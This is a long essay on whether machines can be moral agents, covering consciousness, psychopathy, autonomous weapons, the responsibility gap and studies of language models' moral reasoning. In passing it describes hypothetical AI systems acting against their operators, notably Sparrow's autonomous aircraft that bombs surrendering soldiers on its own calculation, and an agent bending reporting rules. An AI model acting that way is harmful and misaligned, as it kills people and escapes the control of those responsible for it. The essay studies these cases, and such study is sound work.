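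Semler gives three replies to the main objection, Rodogno's example of the blind woman. First, a person who misses a few inferences about red still has the concept. Second, the woman could learn that blue calms people, and might even work out that red suggests anger because fire and blood are red. Third, a zombie would use the word "wrong" exactly as people do. The first two replies are persuasive. The third is true by definition, so it shows at most that correct use without feeling is conceivable. Semler accepts that whether engineers could achieve this may be an open empirical question.

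Responding to moral reasons has three parts. In Semler's example, Aleks can get home faster by a path on which he would injure a bystander. He has to notice that someone would get hurt, treat this as a reason against taking the path, and change his route because of it. Someone who knows that causing pain is a reason against an act can still be bad at noticing when someone would get hurt, for instance because he has trouble reading faces. None of the three parts seems to need conscious experience, because Aleks could learn about the bystander from a description as well as from a scream.

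Véliz objects that an agent can change course for a reason only if it can "feel the pull" of that reason. Semler answers that this feeling is common but not necessary, since people often follow an argument that doesn't move them emotionally, and sometimes have to act against their feelings. She mentions the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who argued that unmanned weapons might behave more ethically than soldiers because they feel no fear or frustration. But feelings also help people notice moral problems and act on them quickly. If a flinch makes Aleks stop in time, the engineers would have to give the robot something else that makes it stop in time.

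Moral understanding is the hardest case. Semler uses the philosopher Alison Hills's account, in which someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of why it is wrong, give that explanation in their own words, and reach the right conclusion about similar cases. A nurse who understands why she must not turn away a patient for being poor could also explain why she must not turn one away for his accent. A clerk with a moral rule book might get both cases right without being able to explain either, like the man in the Chinese room. The abilities Hills describes look like reasoning, and Semler sees no reason why they should require experience.

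Many people would say the robot also needs empathy. Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is representing what someone else feels, from affective empathy, which is feeling it too. Semler thinks cognitive empathy could be enough for the robot. She argues that our own experience often contributes less to our understanding than we suppose. Someone who has been sad may still not understand depression, and people understand that it is wrong to hurt an octopus even though they cannot imagine being one.

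Véliz has a good answer to Semler's examples. She writes that nobody needs to have given birth to sympathise with a woman in labour, but a moral agent needs some sense of what pain and pleasure are like. Everyone in the examples has that sense. Semler concedes that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim is partly speculative. She asks her opponents to explain why knowing that pain is bad is not enough, and why having felt some pain should help anyone understand the rest of morality.

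The second question is difficult for Véliz, since it is unclear how having burnt a hand would help anyone see what is wrong with rigging an election. The first question is easier for her. Asked why pain is bad, the robot can answer that people try to avoid it and that it disrupts their lives, but anyone who has touched a hot stove knows something more. This extra knowledge may not matter much for most triage decisions, because the nurse mainly needs to know how severe the pain is and what is causing it.

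A robot with all four capacities might still have no motive to do what it knew was right. Véliz follows David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally. Semler replies that most philosophers reject the idea that people act only for their own pleasure, and that Kantians think moral motivation should not depend on feelings. The robot could want other people to do well. It might have fewer selfish desires than we do, since satisfying them would bring it no pleasure.

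This reply doesn't fully answer Véliz. A father who runs into the road after his child isn't seeking pleasure, but his terror may be what moves him. To say that the robot could run into the road without any such feeling, Semler needs the theory that defines a desire by what it does, so her answer on motivation depends on her answer on action. She argues that defenders of the consciousness requirement now have to say which capacity needs experience and why, though she doesn't claim to have proved her case.

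### Agents by definition

Semler's conclusion is about what could exist. She writes that simple chatbots are not moral agents and that there is "a long road ahead" to artificial ones. In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), she argues that language models and systems trained by reinforcement learning have no mental states and so cannot act intentionally. She also finds that they have only minimal moral competence. Language models have improved a great deal since she submitted the thesis in January 2025. This might change her finding about competence, but better answers alone would not show that a model has beliefs or desires.

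Floridi and Sanders (2004) argued in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* that moral agents need no consciousness, but they did so by loosening the definition of a moral agent. Under their definition, an agent must respond to its surroundings, be able to change its state without a stimulus, and be able to change the rules by which its state changes. Whether a system meets these conditions depends on the "level of abstraction", meaning the set of features that an observer has chosen to describe.

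A triage program could meet all three. It responds to new patients, reorders the queue as the minutes pass, and adjusts its ordering rules when it receives the results. Floridi and Sanders then define good and evil by a threshold on what the observer can measure. The hospital might require that nobody with a suspected heart attack waits more than ten minutes. The program is morally good if all its actions respect that threshold and evil if any action violates it. They call this "mind-less morality", and it can also cover animals and organisations. They separate it from responsibility, so they don't have to claim that anyone could blame the program.

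This vocabulary could help people decide which systems to monitor or switch off, but Himma and Véliz could accept all its classifications and still deny that the program judges anything. The definition also seems too broad. A thermostat that learned a ward's routine might qualify as a moral agent, with a minimum safe temperature as its threshold. A nurse who once kept a heart patient waiting for eleven minutes would count as evil, at least at that level of abstraction. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels of abstraction to show differences between people and computers. It also asks whether a program that rewrites itself could become autonomous enough that its designer was no longer responsible for it.

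Semler keeps the stricter definition, under which a moral agent acts for moral reasons and can be responsible for its actions. Her argument is harder to make than Floridi and Sanders's, but would prove more if it succeeded.

### What psychopaths know

Psychopaths show little guilt or empathy, though their general intelligence can be normal or high. If they cannot tell right from wrong, this suggests that people need moral emotions to make moral judgements. If they can tell but don't care, people may need those emotions only for motivation.

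An influential study by the psychologist James Blair suggested that psychopaths cannot tell moral rules from conventions. According to *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies*, he tested patients in psychiatric hospitals whom the law classed as having psychopathic disorder. His test drew on research with children. *Psychopaths and blame* explains that even three-year-olds think it is fine to talk in class if the teacher allows it, but think hitting is wrong even with the teacher's permission. Blair's patients did not reliably make this distinction. Surprisingly, they tended to treat conventions like moral rules, saying that breaking them was wrong whoever allowed it, rather than treating hitting as a matter of convention.

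One explanation is that the patients had no empathy, so they could not see that hitting differs from talking in class because it makes a victim suffer. This account is popular but very controversial. The sample was small, and patients who hoped for release might have wanted to sound strict about every rule.

Other research suggests that psychopaths know what is wrong but don't care. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) reported in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* that these traits affected what people chose to do but not what they judged to be right.

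*Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* offers a reason why the evidence on psychopaths conflicts. Several studies had found that psychopaths made normal judgements about standard dilemmas, such as whether to kill one person to save several. These dilemmas test abstract principles, which someone might apply correctly without any emotional response to a victim. The researchers therefore asked members of the public about causing physical harm and, separately, about causing emotional distress. Those with more psychopathic traits gave different judgements from the others about causing distress.

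*Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study designed to separate the two explanations more directly. Some online workers said whether they personally found certain acts acceptable, and others said whether society would. If people with psychopathic traits only misunderstood society's standards, the link between those traits and the answers should have been equally strong in both groups. The results suggested that misunderstanding and different personal standards both contributed.

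This evidence therefore doesn't show whether psychopaths fail to recognise wrongs, fail to care about them, or both, and some of it comes from ordinary people with high psychopathy scores rather than from patients. Véliz thinks psychopaths are not full moral agents because they cannot appreciate moral reasons. Semler replies that they may simply be bad moral agents. She adds that if they are not agents at all, the cause may be poor rational self-control rather than a lack of empathy.

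Even clear results about psychopaths would be weak evidence about beings that feel nothing, because psychopaths feel pleasure and pain. Véliz acknowledges this, and claims only that sentience is necessary for moral agency, not that it is sufficient. She adds that psychopaths may be less sensitive to pain, and that more callous psychopaths tend to tolerate it better. But a psychopath lacks something that human judgement normally uses and has nothing designed to replace it, whereas engineers could try to build a replacement into a machine.

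Tassy and colleagues' finding also suggests that testers need to observe what a machine does as well as which acts it labels wrong. A machine might correctly label every wrong act in a test and still perform some of those acts when it was in control.

### A zombie on the night shift

Three patients are waiting in an emergency department. A man has chest pain, a girl with a broken wrist is crying, and an old woman sits quietly and seems slightly confused. An experienced nurse sends the man to be examined first. She then checks the old woman before the girl, because sudden confusion in an old person can be a sign of a dangerous infection. The nurse's zombie twin would do the same. It would gently tell the girl why she had to wait, and it would change the order if the old woman's breathing got worse.

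On Semler's account, the zombie has everything that moral agency requires. It noticed the relevant facts, treated them as reasons, and could explain its decision to the girl's father. If the decision turned out badly, it could admit the mistake and offer to make amends. On Véliz's account, nothing that happens in the room matters to the zombie, so it did not act for the patients' sake.

By definition, the patients get the same treatment from either twin. Even if judging requires experience, that alone gives the hospital no reason to expect worse decisions from something that lacks it. While she waits, the girl might still reasonably prefer the company of a nurse who knows what a broken bone feels like.

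Philosophers stipulated that the zombie behaves like a person, so its success does not show that a machine without experience would do as well. A vague unease may be what makes the real nurse look twice at the old woman. Engineers would have to find a substitute for that unease, and they might fail.

Some philosophers also deny that zombies are possible, because they think anything that worked exactly as a person does would have experiences. If they are right, a machine that fully duplicated the nurse's workings would be conscious, and the consciousness requirement would not exclude it. If zombies are possible, we have to decide whether the nurse's zombie twin is judging. When the twin decides the order of a queue, it is hard to name anything it has failed to do. Véliz's view is more plausible when the decision is whether another month of life is worth a painful treatment, since that depends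 partly on how bad the pain is to live through. Even then, the twin could ask the patient, as a good nurse would.

### If nobody can tell

Nobody can observe another being's experience directly. Researchers can test whether a model's internal information is available for several tasks, but this is evidence of access consciousness and may reveal nothing about experience. Véliz puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that algorithms are sentient. She admits she cannot prove that algorithms feel nothing, but she cannot prove this about rocks either. She suspects that sentience may require a biological body, but allows that caution might be appropriate if machines became very similar to us.

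Floridi and Sanders use the same difficulty to argue against the consciousness requirement. We treat other people as moral agents because of what we can observe, so a requirement that nobody can check seems unnecessary. *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (Behdadi and Munthe, 2020) describes a more cautious proposal by Johansson. On this proposal, moral agency may require mental states, but we should treat anything that shows the usual signs of them as if it had them.

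It is sensible to treat what other people say about their feelings as evidence of what they feel, because they have bodies and histories like ours. It is less sensible with language models, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing about feelings. A model could produce a moving description of guilt whether or not it felt any. A model that denies having feelings gives us equally little evidence, since its developers may have trained it to deny them.

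If nobody can tell whether a system is conscious, nobody can establish the premise that it lacks consciousness. The argument from mind then shows only that the system's outputs might not be judgements, so a prohibition would have to cover any system that might not be judging. Such a prohibition could do little harm when a rested nurse is available, but a lot when nobody else can examine the patient for six hours. Semler's view avoids this problem because testers could look for her four capacities without knowing whether the system feels anything, though they would still have to distinguish moral understanding from a good imitation of it.

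Véliz's main practical worry is that if people treat software as a moral agent, those who designed and deployed it will escape blame and become careless. A hospital can avoid this by making named people answerable for what its software does, without having to settle whether the software is conscious. Behdadi and Munthe similarly recommend that philosophers stop debating the conditions for moral agency and ask which human practices should include machines. A hospital might let software order the queue of patients, for example, but require a person to decide when to stop treating someone. Semler would accept that some decisions may need a conscious agent, but she thinks anyone who proposes a rule that requires one has to explain what experience contributes to that particular decision.

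## Do a machine's reasons matter if its decisions are right?

Purves and colleagues have a possible answer to Semler's challenge for decisions to kill in war. Besides arguing that nobody can codify moral judgement, they argue that a machine, unlike a soldier, cannot kill for a reason, and that this matters even if the machine always picks the right target.

1. Anyone who kills in war should do so for the right reasons.
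2. Autonomous weapons do not act for reasons at all, so they cannot act for the right ones.
3. So there is something wrong with letting them decide whom to kill, even when they make no mistakes.

Suppose a soldier shoots a gunman who is about to fire on a village. On one theory of action, the soldier acts for a reason because he wants to protect the villagers and believes that shooting the gunman will protect them. On another, he acts for a reason because he takes the danger to the villagers to count in favour of shooting. A drone might shoot the same man at the same moment, but Purves and colleagues think it would not have that desire and belief, or take the danger to count in favour of shooting.

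### The sociopath and the racist

Purves and colleagues support the argument with two imaginary soldiers who fight in a just war and kill only lawful targets. One is a sociopath who takes no pleasure in hurting anyone but never treats the harm he does as a reason against doing it. The other is a racist who enlists because the invading army consists mainly of an ethnic group he hates, and the war lets him kill its members legally. Purves and colleagues expect most people to see something wrong with sending either man if the army could send someone with better motives. If there is something wrong with it, a killer's reasons matter even when every target is lawful.

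A machine is more like the sociopath than the racist, because the racist has a reason, though a vile one. No army can screen out every sociopath, but Purves and colleagues distinguish tolerating a few from adopting a policy of sending large numbers of them to fight. They think deploying autonomous weapons would be more like adopting that policy.

However, we may be uneasy about the sociopath because a man who doesn't care about harm might well break the rules once his officers stop watching. That risk is hard to ignore even when philosophers stipulate that he never will. The racist is a better test, since he seems objectionable no matter how carefully he behaves. But his case mainly supports the view that people shouldn't kill out of hatred, which a machine that acts for no reasons never does.

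Purves and Jenkins later conceded this point in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, written with Skerker. They admit that the objection "cuts both ways", and that if most soldiers killed from evil motives, it would favour replacing them with machines. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) goes further, arguing that a weapon incapable of acting for the wrong reasons is morally preferable to ordinary troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right ones. Suppose soldiers would carry out 70 of 100 lawful killings to protect people and 30 out of revenge, while machines would carry out all 100 for no reason. The argument from right reasons does not settle whether avoiding the 30 vengeful killings is worth losing the 70 well-motivated ones.

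### Does the motive change the act?

A man who pulls a child out of a river to collect a reward has done the right thing, though we may think less of him for his motive. Many philosophers would similarly say that the racist soldier's motive makes him a bad man but doesn't make the shooting wrong. Purves and colleagues note that their objection also fits Julia Markovits's account of moral worth, on which an act has moral worth if the agent does it for the reasons that make it right. On that account, the objection is that machines cannot perform morally worthy acts. But an act can be right without having moral worth, as the rescue was, so this version of the objection doesn't settle whether the machine has done anything wrong.

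Some philosophers make rightness depend on motive. Michael Slote holds that an act is right only if it comes from a virtuous motive. Augustine, and later Thomas Aquinas, cared about a soldier's state of mind as well as his conduct. The modern law of armed conflict, by contrast, does not require a right intention for going to war, and some writers defend the omission because intentions are hard to establish.

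The claim that killers need the right reasons is more persuasive when applied to policy. A state that deliberately filled its army with racists would be endorsing their hatred, even if they obeyed every rule. It is less clear what a state endorses by sending a machine, which might reflect indifference to the enemy or a wish to avoid hitting civilians.

### Can a machine have reasons?

The second premise, that machines act for no reasons, depends on what a reason is. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* objects that this premise relies on an outdated picture of AI, in which programs only follow rules someone wrote. A network that learns chess becomes sensitive to considerations that guide its moves, such as the safety of its king. The essay suggests training military robots similarly, on battlefield recordings that people have scored for how morally acceptable each action would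 be. It also proposes "machine guilt", a state that registers a wrong action and its seriousness, then revises whatever led to it, and that need not involve any feeling.

Such a robot could have reasons if something counts as a reason because of the part it plays in producing an action. Semler's account of desire would allow this too. But being sensitive to a consideration doesn't show that the robot treats it as a moral reason, since the network that relied on army trucks was also sensitive to trucks. Skerker and colleagues doubt that a machine could recognize that moral rules differ in kind from the rules of a game or of matching shirts and ties. They also think that acting for reasons probably requires phenomenal consciousness, so evidence about what a robot's internal states do would not satisfy them.

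Giving machines reasons would not be wholly reassuring either, because a machine that can act for good reasons can presumably act for bad ones.

The commander's reasons may be enough. An officer who launches a drone to stop an invasion has a reason for the attack, just as she would if she fired a missile. But she probably won't know whom the drone will strike, so her reason for the attack may not be a reason to strike the particular man it selects. An artillery officer may know as little about the people his shells hit, but he chooses where to aim.

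Purves and colleagues accept that the contrast has an odd consequence for landmines. An ordinary mine explodes under anyone, whereas an improved mine might recognise a child and not explode. Only the improved mine chooses whom to kill, so the objection about reasons applies only to it. They reply that the objection is pro tanto, meaning that it is a real reason against using the weapon but other reasons can outweigh it. Sparing children is a powerful reason for using the improved mine. They therefore do not argue for an absolute ban, and allow that a weapon could be permissible if it were morally much better than soldiers, for example because it made fewer mistakes.

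Purves and colleagues make a similar allowance for driverless cars. Such a car could have to choose which of two people to hit, and it would do so without moral reasons. But its main benefit is making fewer mistakes of perception and control than a human driver, and they hope that their argument does not condemn it. Passengers, unlike a drone's target, still choose the destination and may be able to take back the controls, so Purves and colleagues also doubt that passengers give up much of their autonomy.

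### Programmer, commander, machine

Even if a decision to kill doesn't have to be made for the right reasons, someone may need to be held responsible for it. In *The responsibility gap*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) argued that learning machines could make this impossible. We hold people responsible only for what they can control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. The maker of a machine normally passes control to the user through a manual that specifies what the machine will do. If a candle burns normally and sets fire to a house, the candle's owner is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is.

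A machine that keeps learning may soon behave in ways not described in any manual. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office building and one day strands an executive for half an hour. Another is a network that detects lung cancer cells, used where there is no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it lean towards false alarms because missing a cancer is worse. If it tells a healthy woman that she has cancer, the designers have done the best they could, and there is no expert to check the diagnosis. Matthias did not think society could realistically give up such machines.

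In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied the problem to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft makes no error. It might have calculated, for instance, that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. If a person did this, prosecutors would charge them with a war crime.

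The aircraft's programmers would be to blame if they had been negligent. But if they warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, the army accepted that risk. They also built the aircraft to learn from experience, so it can make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares holding them responsible to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

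The commanding officer accepted a risk by launching the aircraft, as an artillery officer does when a shell might land in the wrong place. Sparrow thinks this comparison works for existing weapons but not for weapons that really choose their own targets. Orders would influence such a weapon without determining what it did, so the officer could face punishment for a decision she didn't make and couldn't control.

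The machine is the only one left to hold responsible. An army could lock it up or destroy it, but Sparrow argues that this would be punishment only if the machine could suffer, and suffer in a way that would make us feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. Such a machine would be a moral person, so we would have to mourn it as we mourn soldiers, and there would be little point in sending it to die in their place.

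Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make too many of their own choices for their officers to control them but understand too little to be held fully responsible. He thinks a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death, because the dead person's relatives are entitled to know who decided on it and why. He writes that killing without such responsibility treats the enemy "like vermin".

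Requiring an officer to approve every strike would avoid the problem for a time. Sparrow expects armies to drop the requirement, because enemies can jam the radio link and some fights will be over before a person can decide. An officer who approves a target may also depend on software to identify what is on her screen.

Sparrow's argument depends on a different kind of machine from the one in the argument about reasons. His aircraft has something like beliefs, desires and values, and its independence takes the decision away from the commander. Purves and colleagues explicitly reject the idea that a machine has such states. If they are right, it is harder to see how the machine could take the decision away from anyone. It would be more like a very complicated artillery shell, and the person who launched it would usually be the right person to ask about the decision.

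### Negligence and accepted risk

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reject the comparison with child soldiers. They think Joseph Kony and his adult lieutenants are plainly responsible for killings by the children whom their Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed in central Africa. Giving a dangerous tool to someone not yet competent to use it is negligence, as when an instructor lets a learner drive alone. An officer who sends out a half-competent robot is likewise responsible for what it does.

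Heller (2023) discusses direct responsibility separately from command responsibility, the legal doctrine under which commanders can be guilty if they knew, or should have known, that subordinates were about to commit crimes and did nothing to prevent or punish them. Command responsibility is hard to apply to machines because a drone without intentions may be unable to commit a crime. Direct responsibility applies better to an officer who launches a drone knowing that it attacks people who surrender, since she is using it to commit the crime herself. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, argues against Sparrow that our existing moral understanding of war is enough to settle who is to blame for a weapon's wrongful killings.

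Blame is harder to assign when an officer had good grounds to trust the weapon. Simpson and Müller compare such a weapon to a bridge. Engineers build bridges to a tolerance level, the degree of reliability they ought to achieve given the costs and dangers. The builder is to blame if a bridge collapses because someone put too much sand in the concrete, but perhaps nobody is to blame if it collapses in a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years, since making it stronger would have taken money from better uses. A regulator might similarly allow a weapon that wrongly attacks one civilian for every 100 combatants. If its makers met that standard and its commanders used it as instructed, nobody would be to blame for that civilian's death.

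Simpson and Müller thus accept that there can be a gap in blame, but deny that it makes the weapon impermissible. What matters to them is whether it distributes risk fairly. They consider 20 million people who each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so that 40 deaths are expected, and compare several ways of reducing the danger:

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
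| Equal reduction | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Sacrifice of a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Unequal reduction | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Sacrificing a minority saves more lives than the equal reduction, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as before, for the sake of everyone else. The unequal reduction makes nobody worse off. Simpson and Müller think accurate robots would be like the unequal reduction, because one country's soldiers would leave the battlefield and the other country's civilians would be safer. They require that the robots endanger civilians less than an all-human army would, and that the danger be as low as technology allows.

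This is a good answer for a war that would happen anyway. But some critics worry that leaders would start wars more readily if none of their own soldiers could die. If robots halved the civilian deaths in each war but tripled the number of wars, total civilian deaths would rise by half. A fair comparison therefore has to include the wars that robots would make possible.

### What shells cannot grasp either

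The dignity argument is an objection to the way a person dies, regardless of who is to blame. Peter Asaro (2012) argues in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* that states and individuals have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a person has judged it legitimate "in each and every case". Asaro links this to due process, which allows an accused person to question the rules and appeal to human understanding. An autonomous drone has no human understanding for its target to appeal to. Christof Heyns (2017), a human rights lawyer, argues that people targeted by such weapons are treated as objects to process, with nobody considering at that moment whether they have to die.

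One objection is that shells and mines don't understand what it means to take a life either, and the officer who fires a shell may never learn whom it killed. Supporters of the dignity argument can accept part of this. Sparrow condemns anti-personnel mines for much the same reason, since nobody takes responsibility for who steps on them, and the Ottawa Treaty of 1997 bans them. But most people who want to ban autonomous weapons don't want to ban artillery, so they must find a difference between the two.

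Skerker and colleagues argue that soldiers on opposing sides have in effect agreed to let one another try to kill them. Each gives up the right not to be a target, but only to someone who can understand what killing is. A soldier who fires a gun does the targeting himself, whereas an autonomous weapon does it for him. They compare this to a client who lets an accountant see her private papers but hasn't allowed him to send them to another firm. Türk only asserted that a machine could not understand the value of a life, but Skerker and colleagues explain why. In their view, people learn what life is worth to others from having projects of their own and knowing that they will die, and a machine has no such experience. Even a missile officer on a submarine far from the target can think about what the strike will do to the people there.

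This account explains why artillery might be different, but it has weaknesses. Many soldiers are conscripts who agreed to nothing, and Skerker and colleagues leave the argument about them for another occasion. A soldier who could actually negotiate terms might prefer to face a machine that was better than any person at noticing a white flag. Skerker and colleagues also present their theory mainly as an explanation of why people find these weapons grotesque, and one of the three doesn't share the feeling that being killed by a robot is worse than being killed by a terrorist.

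In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) holds that respect for an enemy requires a relationship between the people who kill and the people they kill. According to Skerker and colleagues, he accepts that a weapon may not be able to break this relationship unless it is a full moral agent. If the weapon is only a means, the person who launches it is still the killer, and the case looks much like the use of artillery. If it is a full moral agent, it can take on the relationship itself.

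*Crimes of Dispassion* argues that autonomous killing dehumanises the officers who order attacks as well as their targets, because official authorisation and routine weaken moral restraint, and the technology strengthens both effects. This claim depends less on what a machine can understand than on how officers come to behave, so researchers could look for evidence of it.

### A machine that wrongly kills two people instead of twenty

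Suppose soldiers at a set of checkpoints would wrongly kill 20 people in a year, and machines would wrongly kill two. The objection about reasons would still apply, because the machines would not act for reasons, but in Purves and colleagues' own view other considerations could outweigh it. Saving eighteen lives would seem to be enough to do so, unless the soldiers' good motives matter much more than most people think. If both would kill the same number, the objection might decide which to use.

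The responsibility gap would shrink to two wrongful deaths, and a flawless machine would cause none. But Sparrow wants someone to be responsible for lawful killings too, so perfect accuracy would not satisfy him. A state could meet much of this demand by naming the officer who decided to use the machines and requiring her to explain each death to the family. It could be fair to hold her responsible for choosing the machines and for the conditions in which she used them, though perhaps not for an error nobody could have foreseen.

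The dignity argument would be unaffected, because it does not depend on mistakes. It would apply even to an armed attacker whom the machine was right to stop. But the 18 people whom the soldiers would have killed by mistake have dignity too, and someone who prefers the soldiers has to explain to them why how people die matters more than whether they die.

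## How well do current language models reason about moral cases?

The checkpoint machines were imaginary, and nobody has shown that a language model could match their accuracy on decisions that need moral judgement. Researchers have mostly tested how models answer written moral questions and disagree about how to interpret the answers.

Much of this research now uses a distinction that Julia Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, drew in *Nature* in 2026. They distinguish moral performance, which is producing acceptable moral answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the considerations that make them acceptable. If a model gives a nurse good advice not to lie to a dying patient, it has performed well, but it is competent only if the advice depended on something relevant, such as what the patient wants to know, and not just on the word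 "lie" in the question. Testers can look for competence by changing a case and seeing whether the answer changes when it should, because the definition doesn't mention feelings or consciousness.

Haas and colleagues also described a "facsimile problem", which *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) summarises as the possibility that a model may imitate moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. This is the moral version of a shortcut, and famous dilemmas are a poor test for it. Language models have been trained on these dilemmas and on decades of commentary about them, so a good answer to one is weak evidence of competence.

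Joshua May, one of Haas's co-authors, described better tests to the UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site. Testers should write questions that no model has seen, such as the paper's example about artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. A model might condemn this case because it resembles familiar discussions of incest, even though it is quite different. Testers should also vary the details of a case. A model should judge a lie to a spouse differently if it is part of a surprise party, but not if someone told it on a Tuesday instead of a Monday. May does not believe that current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be.

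Haas and colleagues argue that competence is probably the best evidence that a model will keep performing well when many people use it. A hospital can't test a triage system on every future patient, but if the system gives good answers because of the features that matter, the hospital has some reason to expect good answers about new patients too.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, define moral competence differently, as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. A model could presumably do this for irrelevant reasons. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* attributes some of the conflicting conclusions about how capable the models are to such differences in definition.

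### Advice that people like

Most of the favourable evidence is about performance. In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues reported in *Scientific Reports* that people credited a language model with moral expertise rivalling that of an expert ethicist. According to May, studies have found that many people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to that of the Ethicist column in *The New York Times*.

People who rate advice are partly rating how well it is written. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) calls the tendency to perceive a mind behind fluent text "linguistic pareidolia", as when people see faces in clouds. Since training rewards answers that raters like, we would expect high ratings whether or not the models were competent. Ratings also don't measure what happened to people who took the advice.

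Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* goes further than Dillion's study and claims that current systems are "probably more adept at moral reasoning than the median human". It invites doubters to give a leading model, with reasoning switched on, a favourite philosophical example or a personal dilemma. The personal dilemma is the better test, since philosophers have probably already published several answers to the favourite example.

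Vanessa Cheung and colleagues reported in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025 that language models exaggerate some human biases in moral decisions. The models preferred inaction more strongly than people did, and their answers changed with how the researchers worded the question.

Suppose a doctor asks whether to move a ventilator from a patient who will almost certainly die to one who would probably live. A model that leans towards inaction would advise against it. Some philosophers would agree, because they think taking a ventilator away from someone is worse than failing to provide one, so a preference for inaction is not obviously an error. It is much harder to defend a model whose advice changes with the wording of the question. If the model answers "no" both to "Should I move the ventilator?" and to "Should I leave it where it is?", at least one answer must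 be wrong.

### A bad smell before the accident

Psychologists have reported that people are more helpful when they can smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, looked for similar effects in language models. They collected 30 short texts and 30 pictures, each set split evenly among pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. A text might describe a picnic or a foul smell. They removed anything extreme, such as a death in the family, because such an event might excuse someone from an ordinary duty.

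The researchers then placed this material before moral questions. The largest set included 687 easy choices, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, and 680 hard ones. They measured the probability each model assigned to the option that followed a common moral rule, such as not killing. They tested three small models and one large one, OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

The abstract reports that irrelevant material shifted moral judgements by more than 30% even in unambiguous cases. That figure comes from Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, when it was given unpleasant texts. But pleasant and neutral texts also lowered this model's probability of choosing the moral option. Across the four models, unpleasant texts lowered that probability by at most a little over 10 percentage points more than neutral texts did. Much of the reported shift therefore seems to come from adding any text at all, rather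 than from the text being unpleasant.

Unpleasant texts made GPT-4.1 somewhat less likely to choose the moral option in the easy cases, but had no statistically significant effect on how it judged other people's behaviour, whether in short everyday situations or longer posts from an internet forum. By contrast, they made the small model Qwen3 4B over 20 points more likely to call other people's actions wrong.

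These results are a reason for caution about running a small, cheap model on a drone or a ward computer. Notes about real patients are full of irrelevant detail, including complaints about the smell. The study is much weaker evidence about large models, and in most of its tests the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning first.

Worryingly, language models' moral judgements can depend on a person's gender and the pronoun used for them. In *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026) asked nine models to judge whether sentences such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard" were fair. They wrote 27 versions of each of 550 sentences, changing only who the sentence was about. The most accurate model, Grok 4 Fast Reasoning, was 19.6% more likely to judge a sentence fair if it was about one non-binary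 person, and 22.9% more likely to judge it unfair if it addressed a group of men as "you".

Half the sentences were fair, so guessing would score 50%, and even Grok averaged only 76%. The sentences were short and rather artificial, and a triage system would have much stronger evidence than a pronoun. But a patient's sex is in nearly every medical record and is sometimes medically relevant, so a hospital could not delete it.

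Changes to a prompt that carry no information can also affect a model's answers. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* used dilemmas about whom a driverless car should spare. Changing how the prompt labelled the options sometimes changed which lives a model appeared to value more. One of the models was from the Llama 2 family, which is now old, and a driverless car need not make such decisions by answering multiple-choice questions. But the study is a good reason to distrust any claim about a model's values that rests on one way of asking.

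### Philosophers' checklists

All these tests examine a model's verdicts. In *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined its reasoning instead, because people can reasonably reach different verdicts on a hard case. They collected 1,000 dilemmas, some about people asking for advice and some about an AI system acting alone. In one, a research agent could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules. They recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy to write a checklist for each dilemma of at least 20 things a good answer should include or avoid.

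Each item has a weight from −3 to 3. Suppose a checklist about the ventilator had three items:

- mentions what the patient wanted (weight 3)
- considers who else needs the ventilator (weight 2)
- recommends something illegal (weight −3)

An answer that mentioned the patient's wishes, ignored the other patients and recommended nothing illegal would earn six of the eight points, or 75%. Another language model marks the answers, and its marks agreed fairly well with those of human experts.

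Chiu and colleagues concluded that even the leading models of 2025 fell short in moral reasoning. A model's size and its scores in mathematics and programming did not predict how well it reasoned about moral questions. The models reasoned better within some moral theories, including Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism and Immanuel Kant's ethics of duty, than within others.

The models scored about 70%, but the philosophers did not get full marks either. For 30 of the dilemmas, experts wrote the best answers they could in about 500 words. One group averaged 0.53 out of 1, and another, arguing for the opposite conclusions, averaged 0.55. These similar averages are good evidence that the checklists don't favour one side. The scores also suggest that no answer of reasonable length could mention everything on the list. They aren't directly comparable with the models' scores, because the cases and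 answer lengths differed.

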